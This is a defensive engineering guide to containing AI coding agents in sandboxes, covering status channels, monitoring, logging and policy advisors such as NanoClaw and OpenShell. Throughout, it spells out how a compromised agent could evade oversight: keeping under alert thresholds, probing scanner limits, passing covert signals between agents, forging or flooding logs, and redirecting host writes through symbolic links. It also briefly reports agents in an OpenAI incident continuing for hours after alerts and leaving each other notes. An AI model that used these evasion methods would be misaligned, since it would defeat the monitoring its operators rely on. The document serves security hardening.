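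On the build server, the file in the container should only describe the rules. The proxy and the code host tool should read the rules they enforce from a separate copy on the host. Then, if the agent found a way to alter its file, it would have wrong information, but the enforced rules would not change. A script should generate both copies from the same source whenever an administrator changes a rule, because an outdated description would lead the agent to try destinations that the proxy refuses.

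A read-only configuration doesn't protect the agent's memory, which NanoClaw leaves writable. The build server avoids this problem by starting each task in a fresh container with no saved memory.

### What attackers do with knowledge of the defences

Attackers often survey a machine's defences before they act. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, includes this in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry, *Security Software Discovery*, covers attempts to list the security programs, settings and sensors on a system. Attackers use the results to decide what to do next, including whether to infect the machine fully. If they find strong monitoring, they may leave, wait or choose a quieter method.

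This behaviour is common. MITRE's *Software Discovery* (2019), the broader entry, lists more than 50 groups, campaigns and malicious programs that looked for installed software. One is Siloscape, malware that targets containers and searches for the program that controls Kubernetes. According to MITRE, such searches are hard to prevent because they use ordinary system features.

A sandbox makes it easier to hide the host's security tools from the agent, since a search inside the build server's container finds none of them. Listing them in a status message would undo this. A version number is especially useful to an attacker. MITRE's *Gather Victim Host Information* (2020) notes that attackers can compare versions with public lists of known vulnerabilities. A product's name also helps, because an attacker may be able to buy the product and practise against it on a machine the company doesn't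 monitor.

The agent loses little without these details. If a scanner rejects a file, the agent can remove it without knowing whether the scanner is version 7.2 or 7.3. Administrators should be more careful about withholding facts that an honest agent could use. Hiding the egress allowlist, for instance, makes the agent waste time trying forbidden destinations and doesn't reduce a compromised agent's access.

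### Does secrecy make a defence weaker?

*Kerckhoffs's principle*, one of the rules for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A short key is easier to keep secret and to replace than a whole design.

Saltzer and Schroeder apply the same idea to computer systems under the name *open design*. If a protection mechanism doesn't depend on secrecy, many reviewers can examine it, and users can check for themselves that it is adequate. But according to a footnote on the page, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles*, some security designers disagree. They accept that a mechanism shouldn't rely on an attacker's ignorance, but would still hide its design, because secrecy can make an attack harder and, in particular, more likely to be detected.

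Both views make sense on the build server because prevention and detection depend on secrecy to different degrees. The proxy blocks every destination that isn't on its list, even if an attacker has read the list. Such rules should satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, and publishing them lets the company's own staff find mistakes.

Research on agents offers some support for this. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the system's architecture and tools. The system it describes enforces fixed rules about the paths data may take between agents, tools and databases, and it blocked every attack in the paper's benchmarks. However, the two benchmarks that supplied most of these attacks are older than the system, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the rules and designs an attack to evade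 them.

Detection thresholds are different because they lose much of their value once an attacker learns them, even if the proxy still works as designed. Suppose the proxy raises an alert when a task sends more than 200 MB to the model API in an hour. An agent that knows the threshold can send 190 MB every hour without an alert, while one that doesn't has to send less, which takes longer, or risk discovery.

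A secret threshold gives weaker protection than a secret key. An attacker can often make a reasonable guess at a threshold, and can avoid crossing most thresholds by acting slowly, whereas a cipher has too many possible keys to guess. Kerckhoffs's principle still partly supports keeping thresholds secret, because they can be replaced as easily as keys. That is a good reason to keep them in a file that staff can change quickly.

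Many security tools combine prevention with detection. A malware scanner, for example, blocks files using detection rules that an attacker can evade. A model that reviews an agent's actions has a similar weakness. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a probabilistic monitor denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. For such tools, the company should tell the agent the decision but not the rule behind it.

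Secrecy should only be an additional protection. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, has published a similar view that obscurity often works but operators shouldn't depend on it as their main defence. An administrator can check this by imagining that the agent has learned everything in the "never" rows of the table. If the agent could then avoid an alert for longer, the secrecy was reasonable. If it could open a connection or read a secret, the boundary has a hole, and the administrator should fix it rather than rely on secrecy.

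### Learning the rules by trial

An agent could discover many of the rules by trial and error, which is another reason to disclose the preventive ones. For example, the agent can test which destinations the proxy permits, so hiding the list delays an attacker only slightly and slows an honest agent on every task.

A detection rule is harder to discover this way. If crossing a threshold only raises an alert in the company's central system, the agent gets no response and can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. Each attempt also creates a record that may end the attack.

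This answer relies on two ideas that Saltzer and Schroeder considered but doubted. One is the *work factor*, the effort an attacker needs to get past a defence. The other is *compromise recording*, keeping a record of attacks even when the system doesn't block them. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains that they doubted the first because attackers could often exploit a flaw without laborious trial and error, and the second because an intruder might alter the system's records. Most analysts now accept both ideas. On the build server, the log shipper collects the records from outside the container, so the agent can't erase them without first escaping.

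Scan results are the weak point because the company tells the agent whether each file passed, so a compromised agent could alter a harmful file until the scanner accepted it. If the scanner rejected files with a value above a secret limit between 1 and 1,000, the agent could find the limit in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. It could also start low and raise the value slowly, which would take many more attempts but produce only one rejection.

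The host can make it harder for an agent to search for a version of a file that passes the scan by returning only the file's name and whether it passed, not the rule that matched. It should count all scans as well as rejections, because a slow search produces few rejections. After a third rejected version of the same file, or an unusual number of scans, the host could stop the task and ask a person to look. An honest agent rarely needs more attempts than that, since the library's ordinary build shouldn't produce files that look like malware.

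These counts have to carry over between tasks, because an attacker who can file a hundred bug reports could make one attempt in each, and a counter that restarts with every container would miss the pattern. The records protect the company only if someone acts on them. In the OpenAI incident, staff received alerts but the agents could still continue for hours, so the system should stop the agent automatically when it detects one of a few clear patterns.

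### When a monitor fails

Suppose the log shipper crashes while the agent is working. The company could let the agent continue and tell it that the server is no longer collecting logs. An honest agent can't do anything useful with this information, because it has no access to the log shipper to repair it, but a compromised agent would learn that its next actions may leave no record.

Continuing without telling the agent is only slightly better. The agent may have caused the crash, for example by producing output that the log shipper couldn't process, and it may guess that it succeeded. The company would also have no record of what happened next, whether or not the agent knew.

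The host should therefore halt the agent when a required monitor fails. It can freeze the container's processes and have the proxy stop forwarding requests. This also removes the main benefit of attacking a monitor, since an agent that crashes the log shipper will be halted. The build server's start-up script already follows a similar rule before a task begins, as Davidovich and colleagues did in their experiment.

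Missing information needs the same treatment as a failed program. The system that Sankar and colleagues built denies an action if a fact that a rule needs, such as the status of an order, is missing or unreadable. A simpler design might treat the missing fact as "false", and a rule against changing shipped orders would then allow a change whenever the shipping status was unavailable.

The company can safely tell the agent when a preventive service is down. If the proxy stops working, the agent's requests fail anyway, so saying that the connection is temporarily unavailable gives an attacker no opportunity and saves an honest agent from looking for a fault in its own code. The company should withhold the status only of tools whose failure would let the agent act unseen.

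If the agent halts whenever a monitor fails, an attacker who can crash a monitor can also stop the agent's work. For a bug-fixing agent, this means a delayed pull request, which is much less serious than an unrecorded intrusion. A company should reconsider the rule for an agent that controls something physical, where a sudden stop could be dangerous. It could also let the agent keep working while the log shipper is briefly down, if the host keeps a complete copy of the logs on its own disk until the shipper returns.

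After a halt, staff need to find out what the agent did between the monitor's last record and the freeze. If they can't, they should discard the container and restart the task from a fresh copy of the library. If the records are complete, the host can resume the agent with a message that it was paused. The agent may notice from the clock how long the pause lasted, but the monitor is working again by then.

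## Building a channel that reports status and accepts no commands

When the proxy refuses a download, it can give the build server's agent the reason in its reply, but other events produce no reply. If the endpoint detection program stops a test, or the kernel kills a compiler that uses too much memory, the agent sees only that the program died. A *status channel*, which reports facts chosen by the host and accepts no commands, can give the agent the reason.

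A channel like this has to meet five requirements:

1. **Only the host writes to it.** The agent can't change, delete or replace a message.
2. **The fields and their values are fixed.** Each field holds one code from a short list, which leaves no room for a secret or a stranger's text.
3. **The host interprets nothing that the agent sends.** The agent then has no parser to attack and no request to disguise.
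4. **Each sandbox has its own copy.** Two agents could use a shared one to exchange messages.
5. **Enforcement never depends on what the agent does with the message.** The proxy blocks a forbidden destination even if the agent ignores the status.

A well-meaning company can break the fifth requirement by writing "stop" into the status and counting on the agent to obey. If the agent has to stop, the host should freeze its container instead.

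On the build server, three fields are enough:

| Field | Possible values | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services | Both available, mirror unavailable, code host tool unavailable, both unavailable | 4 |
| Latest build | Not rejected, rejected by the scanner | 2 |
| Last thing the host stopped | Nothing, forbidden destination, forbidden action on the code host, memory limit, process limit, time limit, security rule, other | 8 |

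The channel has no status code for a model API outage because the agent can't read anything while the API is down. The library's build produces a single archive, so the scan result doesn't need to include a file name. The file that describes the agent's limits also contains the prewritten advice for each status code.

### Four ways to deliver the status

| Design | What the host must parse | What can go wrong |
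| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot file on a read-only mount | Nothing | The agent reads an old or half-written file, or the mount contains more than the status |
| Socket that sends one message and closes | Nothing, but it has to accept connections | Too many connections exhaust the program, or a later version starts to read requests |
| Local web endpoint that only answers reads | The method, path and headers of each web request | The parser has a flaw, or another address on the same server changes something |
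| Pair of message stores with one writer each | The agent's store and every message in it | The agent damages the store, or the host acts on what a message contains |

With a snapshot file, the program that writes the status has no connection to the agent. The agent's request to open the file still goes to the host's kernel (in an ordinary container), gVisor, or a microVM's file-sharing service. But the agent already reaches its working copy the same way, so the file gives it very little more to attack. The disadvantage is that the agent has to check the file from time to time.

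A socket gives the agent a current message whenever it connects, and a failed connection shows at once that the service is missing. The host has to limit the number of connections and must not wait for a slow reader. The main danger is that a developer may later add a one-word request so the agent can choose between a short and a long status. The program then reads the agent's input, and developers tend to add more requests.

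A web endpoint is convenient because nearly every programming language includes a web client. But the server has to parse each request before it can refuse it, and accepting only GET requests doesn't make the endpoint safe, as the Kubernetes permission showed. If the company needs a web endpoint, the server should ignore the path and return the same document for every request.

Message stores suit an agent that has to both send and receive messages. Only the store that the host writes to can serve as a status channel. The build server's agent doesn't need a second store, so the company should use the snapshot file. For a microVM without shared directories, a one-message connection over vsock would be a good substitute.

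### What a Unix socket lets the agent do

A Unix socket works in both directions, so the agent can send data through it even if the host only means to report a status. On Linux, removing write permission from the socket file stops the agent from connecting at all. The host's program can instead close its receiving side as soon as it accepts a connection, which makes the agent's later attempts to send fail. Any data that arrived earlier disappears when the connection closes, as long as the program never reads it.

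The host can also ask the kernel which process opened the connection and which user and group it runs as. The agent can't simply claim another identity, because the kernel supplies these details. But all the programs in the agent's container usually run as the same user, so a hostile test looks the same as the agent runtime. Under gVisor, the host sees gVisor's own process. Creating a separate socket for each sandbox and mounting it nowhere else is more reliable, since any program that connects must then belong to that sandbox.

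Finally, a program can send an open file through a Unix socket. The receiver can then use the file even if it had no permission to open it, much like the capability in Hardy's remedy. If the host accidentally sent an open directory, the agent might reach other host files through it. The agent could also send the host so many open files that the receiving program reaches its limit on them. A status program should never send an open file or ask the kernel for one.

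NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell's Docker sandboxes have no network and send their traffic through a private Unix socket to the *supervisor*, the trusted program that enforces the policy. Landlock hides this socket from the agent, and the sandbox won't start if it can't apply that rule.

### Replacing the file and judging its age

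If the host's program edited the status file in place, the agent might read it halfway through a change. The program should write each new message to a temporary file outside the mounted directory, but on the same file system, and then rename it over the old one. Linux replaces the file in one step, so the agent opens either the complete old message or the complete new one.

The administrator has to mount the directory that contains the status file, because a bind mount of the file alone stays attached to the original after a new file replaces it. The agent would then read the first status for the whole task. This error is easy to miss because the first status usually shows no problems.

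Each message should include the time the host wrote it. The program should write a new message every minute, even if nothing has changed, so that the agent can tell a quiet minute from a crashed program. A microVM restored from a saved copy may have the wrong time, so a counter that rises with every update is a useful second check.

| What the agent finds | What it means | What the agent should do |
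| --- | --- | --- |
| A message less than three minutes old | The codes are current | Follow the advice for each code |
| An older message | The current state is unknown | Keep to its permanent limits and continue with other work |
| No file, or a code that isn't on the list | The current state is unknown | Do the same, and mention the problem in the pull request |

A missing status must never count as permission. For instance, a tool shouldn't publish a package just because the status lacks a "hold" code, since deleting the status file would then lift the hold. If the status program fails, the host can restart it and let the agent keep working, because the program doesn't block or record anything.

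The status program should run separately from the log shipper. If one crash stopped both, the agent could tell from an old timestamp that nobody was recording its actions. Before resuming a frozen container, the host should write a new status so that the agent doesn't act on one from before the pause.

The administrator should add the status directory to the list of mounts that the start-up script expects, and test the channel from a fresh container. Attempts by the agent's account to write, rename or delete the file should fail. When the administrator changes a code on the host, the new code should appear in the container within a minute. This also checks that gVisor isn't returning an old copy. The administrator should then stop the status program for four minutes and confirm that the proxy still refuses a forbidden destination.

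### How much information the status can carry

The three fields have 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 possible combinations. Since 64 is 2⁶, each update can carry at most 6 bits of information. A free-text field can carry far more:

| | Three fixed fields | One text field of 200 eight-bit characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bits per update | 6 | 1,600 |
| Bits per hour, with one update a minute | 360 | 96,000 |
| Time needed to pass on a 256-bit key | 43 updates, or about 43 minutes | One update |

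These are upper limits, which somebody could reach only by controlling every field. They assume that the host writes on a fixed schedule. If it wrote each update as soon as something changed, the timing could carry information too. A free choice among the 60 seconds of each minute would add almost 6 bits and nearly double the total. For the same reason, a status socket should change its codes only once a minute, however often the agent connects.

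A text field can also contain an instruction. If the host copied an error message from an outside server into the status, whoever ran that server could use the message for prompt injection. A six-bit status can only select from advice the company has already written.

Counting the bits in a status message matters because a program can leak data through outputs it is allowed to produce. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service written by someone else and wants to stop it from passing the data to the service's owner. Blocking unauthorised access isn't enough. For example, the owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the service can encode data in it. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and fixed fields limit a status message in the same way.

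On the build server, the agent corresponds to the service, and a stranger who has taken control of the agent through a bug report corresponds to the owner. Although the status flows into the container, the agent can copy whatever it learns into a pull request, which anyone can read because the library is open source. The company should therefore assume that every status may become public.

Another agent may also be able to influence the status. Suppose the company adds a second agent that works on a private product, and both agents can see whether their shared mirror is available. If an attacker controls both, the private agent can overload the mirror for a minute to send a 1 and leave it alone for a minute to send a 0. The public agent reads the status and writes the result into a pull request. At one bit a minute, sending a 256-bit key would take a little over four hours. If the status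 also named the package that caused the overload, the sender could choose the name and send whole words, as OpenAI's agents did when they left notes in the package service.

Two agents can communicate through a shared file that neither can change. Lampson described systems in which a program can't open a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. A confined program can then send one bit by holding the file open or closing it, and three such files are enough for a steady stream of data. Linux allows something similar, because a program that can only read a file can still lock it, and another program can test for the lock. Two ordinary containers with the same read-only status file could communicate this way.

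Lampson's remedy was to give the confined program a private copy of the file. The company can do the same by writing a separate status file for each sandbox. The files must not be hard links to one another.

Separate files don't help if their contents depend on what another agent does. Lampson's *masking* rule requires that the caller, not the confined program, determine what goes into such a channel. On the build server, each status should depend only on that sandbox's own events and on staff announcements, such as planned maintenance of the mirror. An automatic measurement of the mirror's load would break the rule, because other agents' activity affects that load.

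The agents could still measure the mirror's speed themselves. Lampson called a route like this, which isn't intended for communication, a *covert channel*. Even a small effect on performance can carry a message if the sender uses a suitable code, though it may be slow. Blocking the route completely could mean slowing programs down or generating pointless disk activity, so Lampson suggested limiting its capacity instead. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought the other kinds of channel could be closed with little overhead but closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably.

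The company should first remove free text and shared files, which takes almost no effort. Giving each agent its own mirror, or capping its download rate, takes a little more work and is worthwhile if one of the agents handles confidential code. The company can probably accept the remaining risk.

### NanoClaw's two databases

NanoClaw's agents talk to people through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, so they have to send messages as well as receive them. As NanoClaw's *Architecture* explains, a host process handles the chat services, and each active session has its own container. The two communicate through a pair of SQLite databases, each stored in a file:

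- **`inbound.db`** holds incoming messages, scheduled tasks and the places where the agent may send replies. The host writes it and the container reads it.
- **`outbound.db`** holds the agent's replies, its progress on each message and some session data. The container writes it and the host reads it.

When a message arrives, the host adds it to `inbound.db` and wakes the container. A program in the container checks for new messages every second, marks the message as "processing" in `outbound.db`, calls the model and writes the reply to `outbound.db`. While the container is running, the host checks that file every second, confirms that the agent may write to the destination, and tries up to three times to deliver the reply.

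Each side records its results in its own file. The host notes in `inbound.db` whether it delivered a reply, even though the reply is in `outbound.db`. NanoClaw's host writes to the container's file only to answer a forbidden command without waking the container, or to clear unfinished work after killing it.

NanoClaw separated the files for reliability. Two programs that write to one SQLite file across a container mount can corrupt it, and with two files a crashed container can't damage the host's queue. NanoClaw uses an older SQLite mode because a common one relies on a helper file that doesn't refresh across the mount, so the container would silently miss every new message. The host also opens and closes the database for every change. If the host kept it open, the container would keep seeing the state from its first read.

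This arrangement is a weaker security boundary than it looks. According to NanoClaw's *Container lifecycle*, the folder that holds both databases is writable in the container. NanoClaw's own code allows only one writer per file, but the mount does not force a compromised agent to follow that rule. The host later rereads `inbound.db` to find due tasks, so an agent that altered the file could probably schedule work for itself.

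NanoClaw could fix this by putting `inbound.db` in a separate directory and mounting that directory read-only. Making only the file read-only wouldn't be enough, because SQLite keeps a temporary journal beside the database and uses it to repair the database after a crash. An agent that could write a false journal might cause the host to damage the database.

NanoClaw's *Database schema* describes a table in a central database that lists where each agent may send messages. Only the host can open that database. The agent looks up names in a copy of the table in `inbound.db`, and altering this copy shouldn't let it send messages to a destination the host hasn't approved.

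The host acts on some of what it reads in `outbound.db`, which makes the file a control interface. If a row has the kind "system", the host carries out the action itself. Some requests, such as installing packages, need an administrator's approval before the host builds a new container image. The container also reports how long its current command may run, and the host waits at least that long before killing a container that shows no activity. A compromised agent could keep its container alive by reporting a very long time, unless the host caps the value.

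An agent that serves people in a chat needs most of this, and approvals are a reasonable way to handle its riskiest requests. For an agent that only needs status, `outbound.db` would add a parser and a set of possible actions without any benefit.

### OpenShell's policy advisor

NVIDIA's OpenShell lets an agent read its rules and ask for new ones. This feature, the *policy advisor*, is off by default. NVIDIA describes how it handles a denied web request:

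1. The agent tries to send a request that the policy doesn't allow.
2. The proxy returns a "403" with structured details. They include the destination, the program that sent the request, the method and path, the missing rule, and suggested next steps.
3. The agent reads an instruction file and the current policy. It can also fetch recent denials from `policy.local`, a web address that works only inside the sandbox.
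4. The agent sends `policy.local` a proposal for a new rule, with a short explanation.
5. The gateway, which manages all the sandboxes, stores the proposal as a draft. A program called the *policy prover* checks what the rule would add to the agent's permissions.
6. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft, and can give a reason for rejecting it.
7. The agent waits for the decision. OpenShell reports that an approved rule is active only once the sandbox has loaded it, and the agent can then retry the original request once.

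The structured denial fixes much of what is wrong with a bare "403". Most of the details it adds to the reason code describe the agent's own request, so they reveal little. The same is true of the list of recent denials. OpenShell removes the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, because it often contains tokens, but a secret elsewhere in the address could still appear.

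The agent can read the policy and the denials through a web endpoint, `policy.local`, which serves as a status channel. But the endpoint also accepts proposals, so OpenShell has to parse structured data that the agent wrote. One setting controls both functions, so an administrator who turns off proposals also stops the agent from reading the policy and the denials. The structured "403" remains, but without the added guidance.

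An agent can propose network rules, but it can't ask for access to more files. Even after a proposed host name is approved, the agent can't use it to reach a private network address until a developer adds that address separately.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Policy Advisor*, the short instruction file, tells the agent to use this channel when its task still needs a denied request, rather than accept the denial as final. The agent should submit the narrowest rule it can and retry only after approval. This gives a persistent agent a better option than searching for workarounds, but it also produces more requests for people to review.

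### Automatic approval

An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* stated that the advisor does not grant access automatically. The later developer guide describes two modes. In manual mode, the default, every proposal waits for a person. In auto mode, which an administrator has to turn on, the gateway approves a proposal immediately if the prover has no objection. The prover objects in four cases:

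| Objection | When the prover raises it |
| --- | --- |
| Access to machine credentials | The rule reaches an address where cloud providers hand out a machine's credentials |
| Traffic the proxy can't inspect | A program such as SSH gains access to a host for which the sandbox has a credential |
| New use of a credential | A program gains access to a new host or port where it can use a credential |
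| New type of request | A program that already uses a credential on a host gains another web method, such as DELETE |

NVIDIA calls a proposal provably safe under the prover's model if the prover raises no objections, but that model mostly covers credentials. By these definitions, the prover would not object to an ordinary outside server for which the sandbox has no credential, and a compromised agent could send the company's source code there. The four cases also don't seem to cover a new path on a familiar host. If an agent may already send POST requests to one repository, a rule that allows POST requests to another repository on the same host adds no new host or method.

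NVIDIA may have changed the prover since. According to the OpenShell product page, it checks permissions against boundaries the operator defines and gives evidence to human and AI reviewers. A boundary that excluded all outside servers would close the most serious gap. NVIDIA also lists many changes in version 0.1.x, so an administrator should check which approval mode and which objections the installed version uses. In the documented design, a gateway-wide mode overrides any single sandbox's setting, so setting the gateway to manual prevents a forgotten sandbox from approving its own rules.

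### When a proposal becomes a command

An administrator can judge a proposal channel by what happens to a proposal that nobody reviews. In OpenShell's manual mode, it stays in the queue, and the policy doesn't change unless a person outside the sandbox approves it. An agent could still exploit a flaw in the parser, flood the queue or write a misleading explanation. NVIDIA advises reviewers to base approval on the structured rule and treat the explanation only as background.

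In auto mode, a proposal can change the policy without anyone reviewing it, so the channel is a control interface. This may be acceptable if the administrator assumes that a compromised agent already has every permission the gateway would approve. Granting those permissions one at a time still helps an honest agent avoid accidents, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can request each one when it becomes useful. OpenShell logs each automatic approval.

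Using a second AI agent as the reviewer doesn't change this, because the reviewer reads text that the first agent wrote and could follow an instruction hidden in it. The harm from a wrong decision depends on what the reviewer can grant. OpenAI describes Codex's automatic review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it decides on individual actions and doesn't change the sandbox's general limits. In OpenShell, by contrast, an approved destination stays open, even after a restart, until somebody destroys and recreates the sandbox.

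The build server doesn't need a proposal channel, because the agent has the same four needs for every task and can mention a missing library in the pull request that a person already reviews. If the company later gives the agent more varied work, it could add proposals in manual mode. It should then start each task in a new sandbox, so that a rule approved for one bug report doesn't still apply to the next.

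## Treating logs, heartbeats and files from the sandbox as untrusted input

A status channel carries facts from the host to the agent. Logs, heartbeats and finished code travel the other way, and most of the programs that read them have more privileges than the agent. On the build server, the log shipper reads the container's output, the code host tool reads the agent's commits, and an administrator may open a log in a terminal as root. A compromised agent controls all of this content, so it can use it to attack programs it can't connect to.

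### What the host recorded and what the sandbox reported

An event is *host-recorded* if a program outside the sandbox observed it or carried it out. Requests in the proxy's log are host-recorded because the proxy itself forwards them. An event is *self-reported* if the only evidence for it comes from inside the sandbox, as with test output or the runtime's own transcript. A compromised agent can omit, change or invent self-reported events, but it would have to escape the sandbox or take over the recording program to falsify a host-recorded one.

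Podala Narasimha therefore sends every action of an agent through a gateway or the Kubernetes API server, which logs it outside the agent, and adds tools that observe programs from the kernel. The build server can collect similar evidence:

| Question after a compromise | What the host can record | What the sandbox's own logs add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the sandbox connect, and how much did it send? | The proxy's log answers this | Nothing reliable |
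| What did it change on the code host? | The code host tool's log answers this | Nothing reliable |
| When did the container start, stop or reach a limit? | The container daemon and the kernel answer this | Nothing reliable |
| Which programs ran inside? | The kernel's audit log answers this for an ordinary container, and gVisor's monitoring for one under gVisor | Details that may be false |
| What did the model tell the runtime to do? | The model's replies, if the proxy saves them | A transcript that may be false |
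| Did the tests pass? | Nothing, unless the company reruns them in a fresh sandbox | Test output that may be false |

The agent's ordinary programs can't alter gVisor's monitoring, but an attacker who takes over the Sentry, gVisor's kernel, could.

The proxy can read the model's replies, which show the commands the model asked for. The replies don't prove that the runtime ran those commands and no others, and a compromised runtime can invent the command output it sends in the next prompt.

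An event recorded by the host can also contain text the agent chose, such as the path in a web address. The proxy's record proves that a request took place and when, but the path needs the same careful handling as anything else the agent wrote.

### Forged and split log lines

Most text logs treat a line break as the end of an entry. If a program copies outside text into such a log unchanged, whoever supplied the text can end the current entry and start a new one. *CWE-117*, from MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this *log forging*. In its example, a web program expects a number but receives other text, which it logs as an invalid value. The text contains a line break followed by a message in the log's usual format, so the log gains a false entry that reports a user logging out and looks the same as a real one to a reader.

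An attacker can forge log entries to hide activity, distort statistics or blame someone else. Stray characters can also break the file's format and make automatic processing fail. Splitting long entries at a fixed length causes a related problem, because the second part begins with whatever text the agent placed there.

The risk is higher when host events and sandbox output share a file. NanoClaw deletes each container when it exits, so the container's output survives only in the host's log. At the debug level, the host copies the container's error output into that log with the container's name attached. After a failed exit, it also logs a warning containing roughly the last ten lines. This helps with repairs, but if the copied text kept its line breaks, a compromised agent could add lines that look like the host's own.

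MITRE recommends accepting only input in a known good form, and encoding output for the program that will read it. A build log can contain almost any text, so the build server has to rely on encoding. JSON encodes a line break inside a value as a backslash and the letter "n", which keeps the entry on one line. Programs that read the log should decode it only once, because a second decoding can turn harmless text into a line break.

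The lack of a matching host record may reveal a forged entry. If a download appears in the sandbox's log but not in the proxy's, either the entry is false or the agent found another route out, and both possibilities are worth investigating.

### Control characters in an administrator's terminal

Terminals treat some character sequences as commands. These *escape sequences* change colours or move the cursor, and some terminals also let them write to the clipboard. When an administrator prints a raw log, the terminal carries out any escape sequences in the log, so an entry can overwrite the line above it on the screen.

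Thomas (2025), in *CVE-2025-55754*, announced that Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server, didn't neutralize ANSI escape sequences in its log messages. If Tomcat ran in a Windows console that supported these sequences, an attacker could request a specially written web address to manipulate the administrator's screen and clipboard, and try to trick the administrator into running the attacker's command. Apache fixed the flaw in versions 11.0.11, 10.1.45 and 9.0.109.

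Apache rated the severity as low, and the attack needs an administrator to make a mistake. An agent in a sandbox could attempt it more easily, because it can print any text and can make a build fail so that somebody reads the log. Programs in Docker's sandboxes can write directly to the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting from it on the host.

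Escape sequences in a build log are weak evidence of an attack, because compilers and test programs use them to colour their output. Sequences that write to the clipboard are much more suspicious. JSON encoding turns escape sequences into visible text, but a viewer that decodes an entry before printing it restores them. The viewer should therefore replace control characters itself, and staff shouldn't print raw logs in a terminal.

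### Flaws in log collectors

A log collector parses text from every program on a machine, often with high privileges, so a mistake in its parser can give an attacker those privileges. Fluent Bit, an open-source collector common in cloud and container systems, has had several such flaws.

Fluent Bit's *Statement on CVE-2024-4323 and its fix* (2024) describes a memory error in versions 2.0.7 to 3.0.3. An internal tracing interface didn't properly check the input names in requests before parsing them. An attacker who could reach the interface could crash the collector, expose secret information or, with much more difficulty, run code. Fluent Bit fixed the flaw in versions 3.0.4 and 2.2.3. An agent that could only write log lines couldn't have exploited it, because log data didn't trigger the error.

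CERT/CC's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (2025) lists five more flaws that a researcher at Oligo Security reported that year. Most involve *tags*, the labels Fluent Bit uses to decide where a record goes.

| Cause | What the attacker has to control | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file output can build a file name from a tag | The tag | Fluent Bit writes outside its log directory |
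| The Docker input copies a container's name into a fixed space without checking its length | The container's name | Fluent Bit crashes or runs the attacker's code |
| The forward input, which takes records from other machines, skips its login check in some configurations | A network connection to that input | Forged records and floods of alerts |
| Three web inputs accept line breaks and path characters in tags | Records sent to those inputs | Forged or misdirected records |
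| The same inputs accept the beginning of a tag's key as a full match | Records sent to those inputs | Records go to the wrong destination |

Fluent Bit's *Scope* (2025) reported no known exploitation and listed 4.1.1 and 4.0.13 as fixed versions, while CERT/CC listed 4.2.0. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *5 CVE's fixed in Fluent Bit* compared the fixes and concluded that one flaw still partly affected 4.1.1. Administrators can avoid this uncertainty by running 4.2.0 or later.

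The build server's agent couldn't have triggered any of the five flaws, because the host chooses the container's name and the tag, and the log shipper accepts no records over the network. Updates are still necessary, since the next flaw may be in the code that reads ordinary lines. Warning signs include a log shipper that crashes or restarts whenever a particular task runs, and files that appear outside its log directory.

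### Floods that fill storage or bury an alert

An agent can disrupt logging simply by producing too much output. If its output fills the disk, other programs on the host may be unable to record anything. It can also print thousands of lines that match a detection rule, so that staff have to find one real alert among the false ones. CERT/CC lists such alert floods as a possible effect of the Fluent Bit flaws.

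The build server's host should slow the container's output when it comes too fast and freeze the container when the task reaches its total output allowance. Discarding the excess, which is the usual response, would help an attacker because the agent could use up its allowance with noise and then act without leaving any self-reported record.

Host-recorded events need their own disk space so noise from the container can't displace them. Alerts that wake somebody at night should depend only on host-recorded events, and the alert system should combine repeated alerts from one task into one alert with a count. The agent can still cause host-recorded events, for example by requesting a forbidden destination a thousand times, but then the combined alert describes a real problem.

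The agent's own files need a disk limit too. Podala Narasimha's example sandbox may use up to 512 MiB of local disk. The build server's hardened settings limit memory, processes and processor time, but the working copy is on the host's disk, so the administrator has to add a disk quota for it. A sudden increase in a task's output or disk use is a useful early sign of a flood.

### Links that redirect the host's writes

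The host sometimes has to put a file where the agent can read it. NanoClaw's host, for example, saves attachments from chat messages in a folder called `inbox`, which the agent can also write to. This allows an attack with a *symbolic link*, a file-system entry that holds the path of another file or directory.

A symbolic link stores a path, and a process that opens the link follows that path in its own filesystem. The same link can therefore lead to one place in the container and another on the host. A compromised agent could replace `inbox` with a link to a host directory, and the host would save the next attachment there with the host's privileges.

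NanoClaw's host now checks for this before it saves a file:

1. It confirms that the inbox and the message's own folder are real directories and not links.
2. It works out the final path, with every link resolved, and refuses the write if the path leaves the session's folder.
3. It creates the file in a mode that fails if anything already exists under that name, including a link the agent put there in advance.

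NanoClaw added these checks in version 2.1.22 on 30 June 2026, according to its *Releases*, after two similar flaws in how the host handled files from the container. VulnCheck's *NanoClaw Host/Container Filesystem Boundary Vulnerability via Outbound Attachment Handling* (2026) describes the first, which affected versions up to 1.2.0. The host trusted message identifiers, file names and links that the container supplied, so a compromised agent could make the host read other files and, in some cases, delete whole directories. NVD's *CVE-2026-56692 Detail* (2026) describes the second, which affected versions before 2.1.17. The host checked an attachment's name but followed links when it copied the file.

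The new checks may still leave a small gap. The documentation for the untrusted-path library in OpenClaw, another agent runtime, warns that checking a path as text can miss a link changed between the check and the write. NanoClaw does more than compare text, but its third step protects only the file's own name. An agent that replaced the message's folder with a link just after the second step might still redirect the write. The host can prevent this by opening the real folder once, keeping it open and creating the file relative to it.

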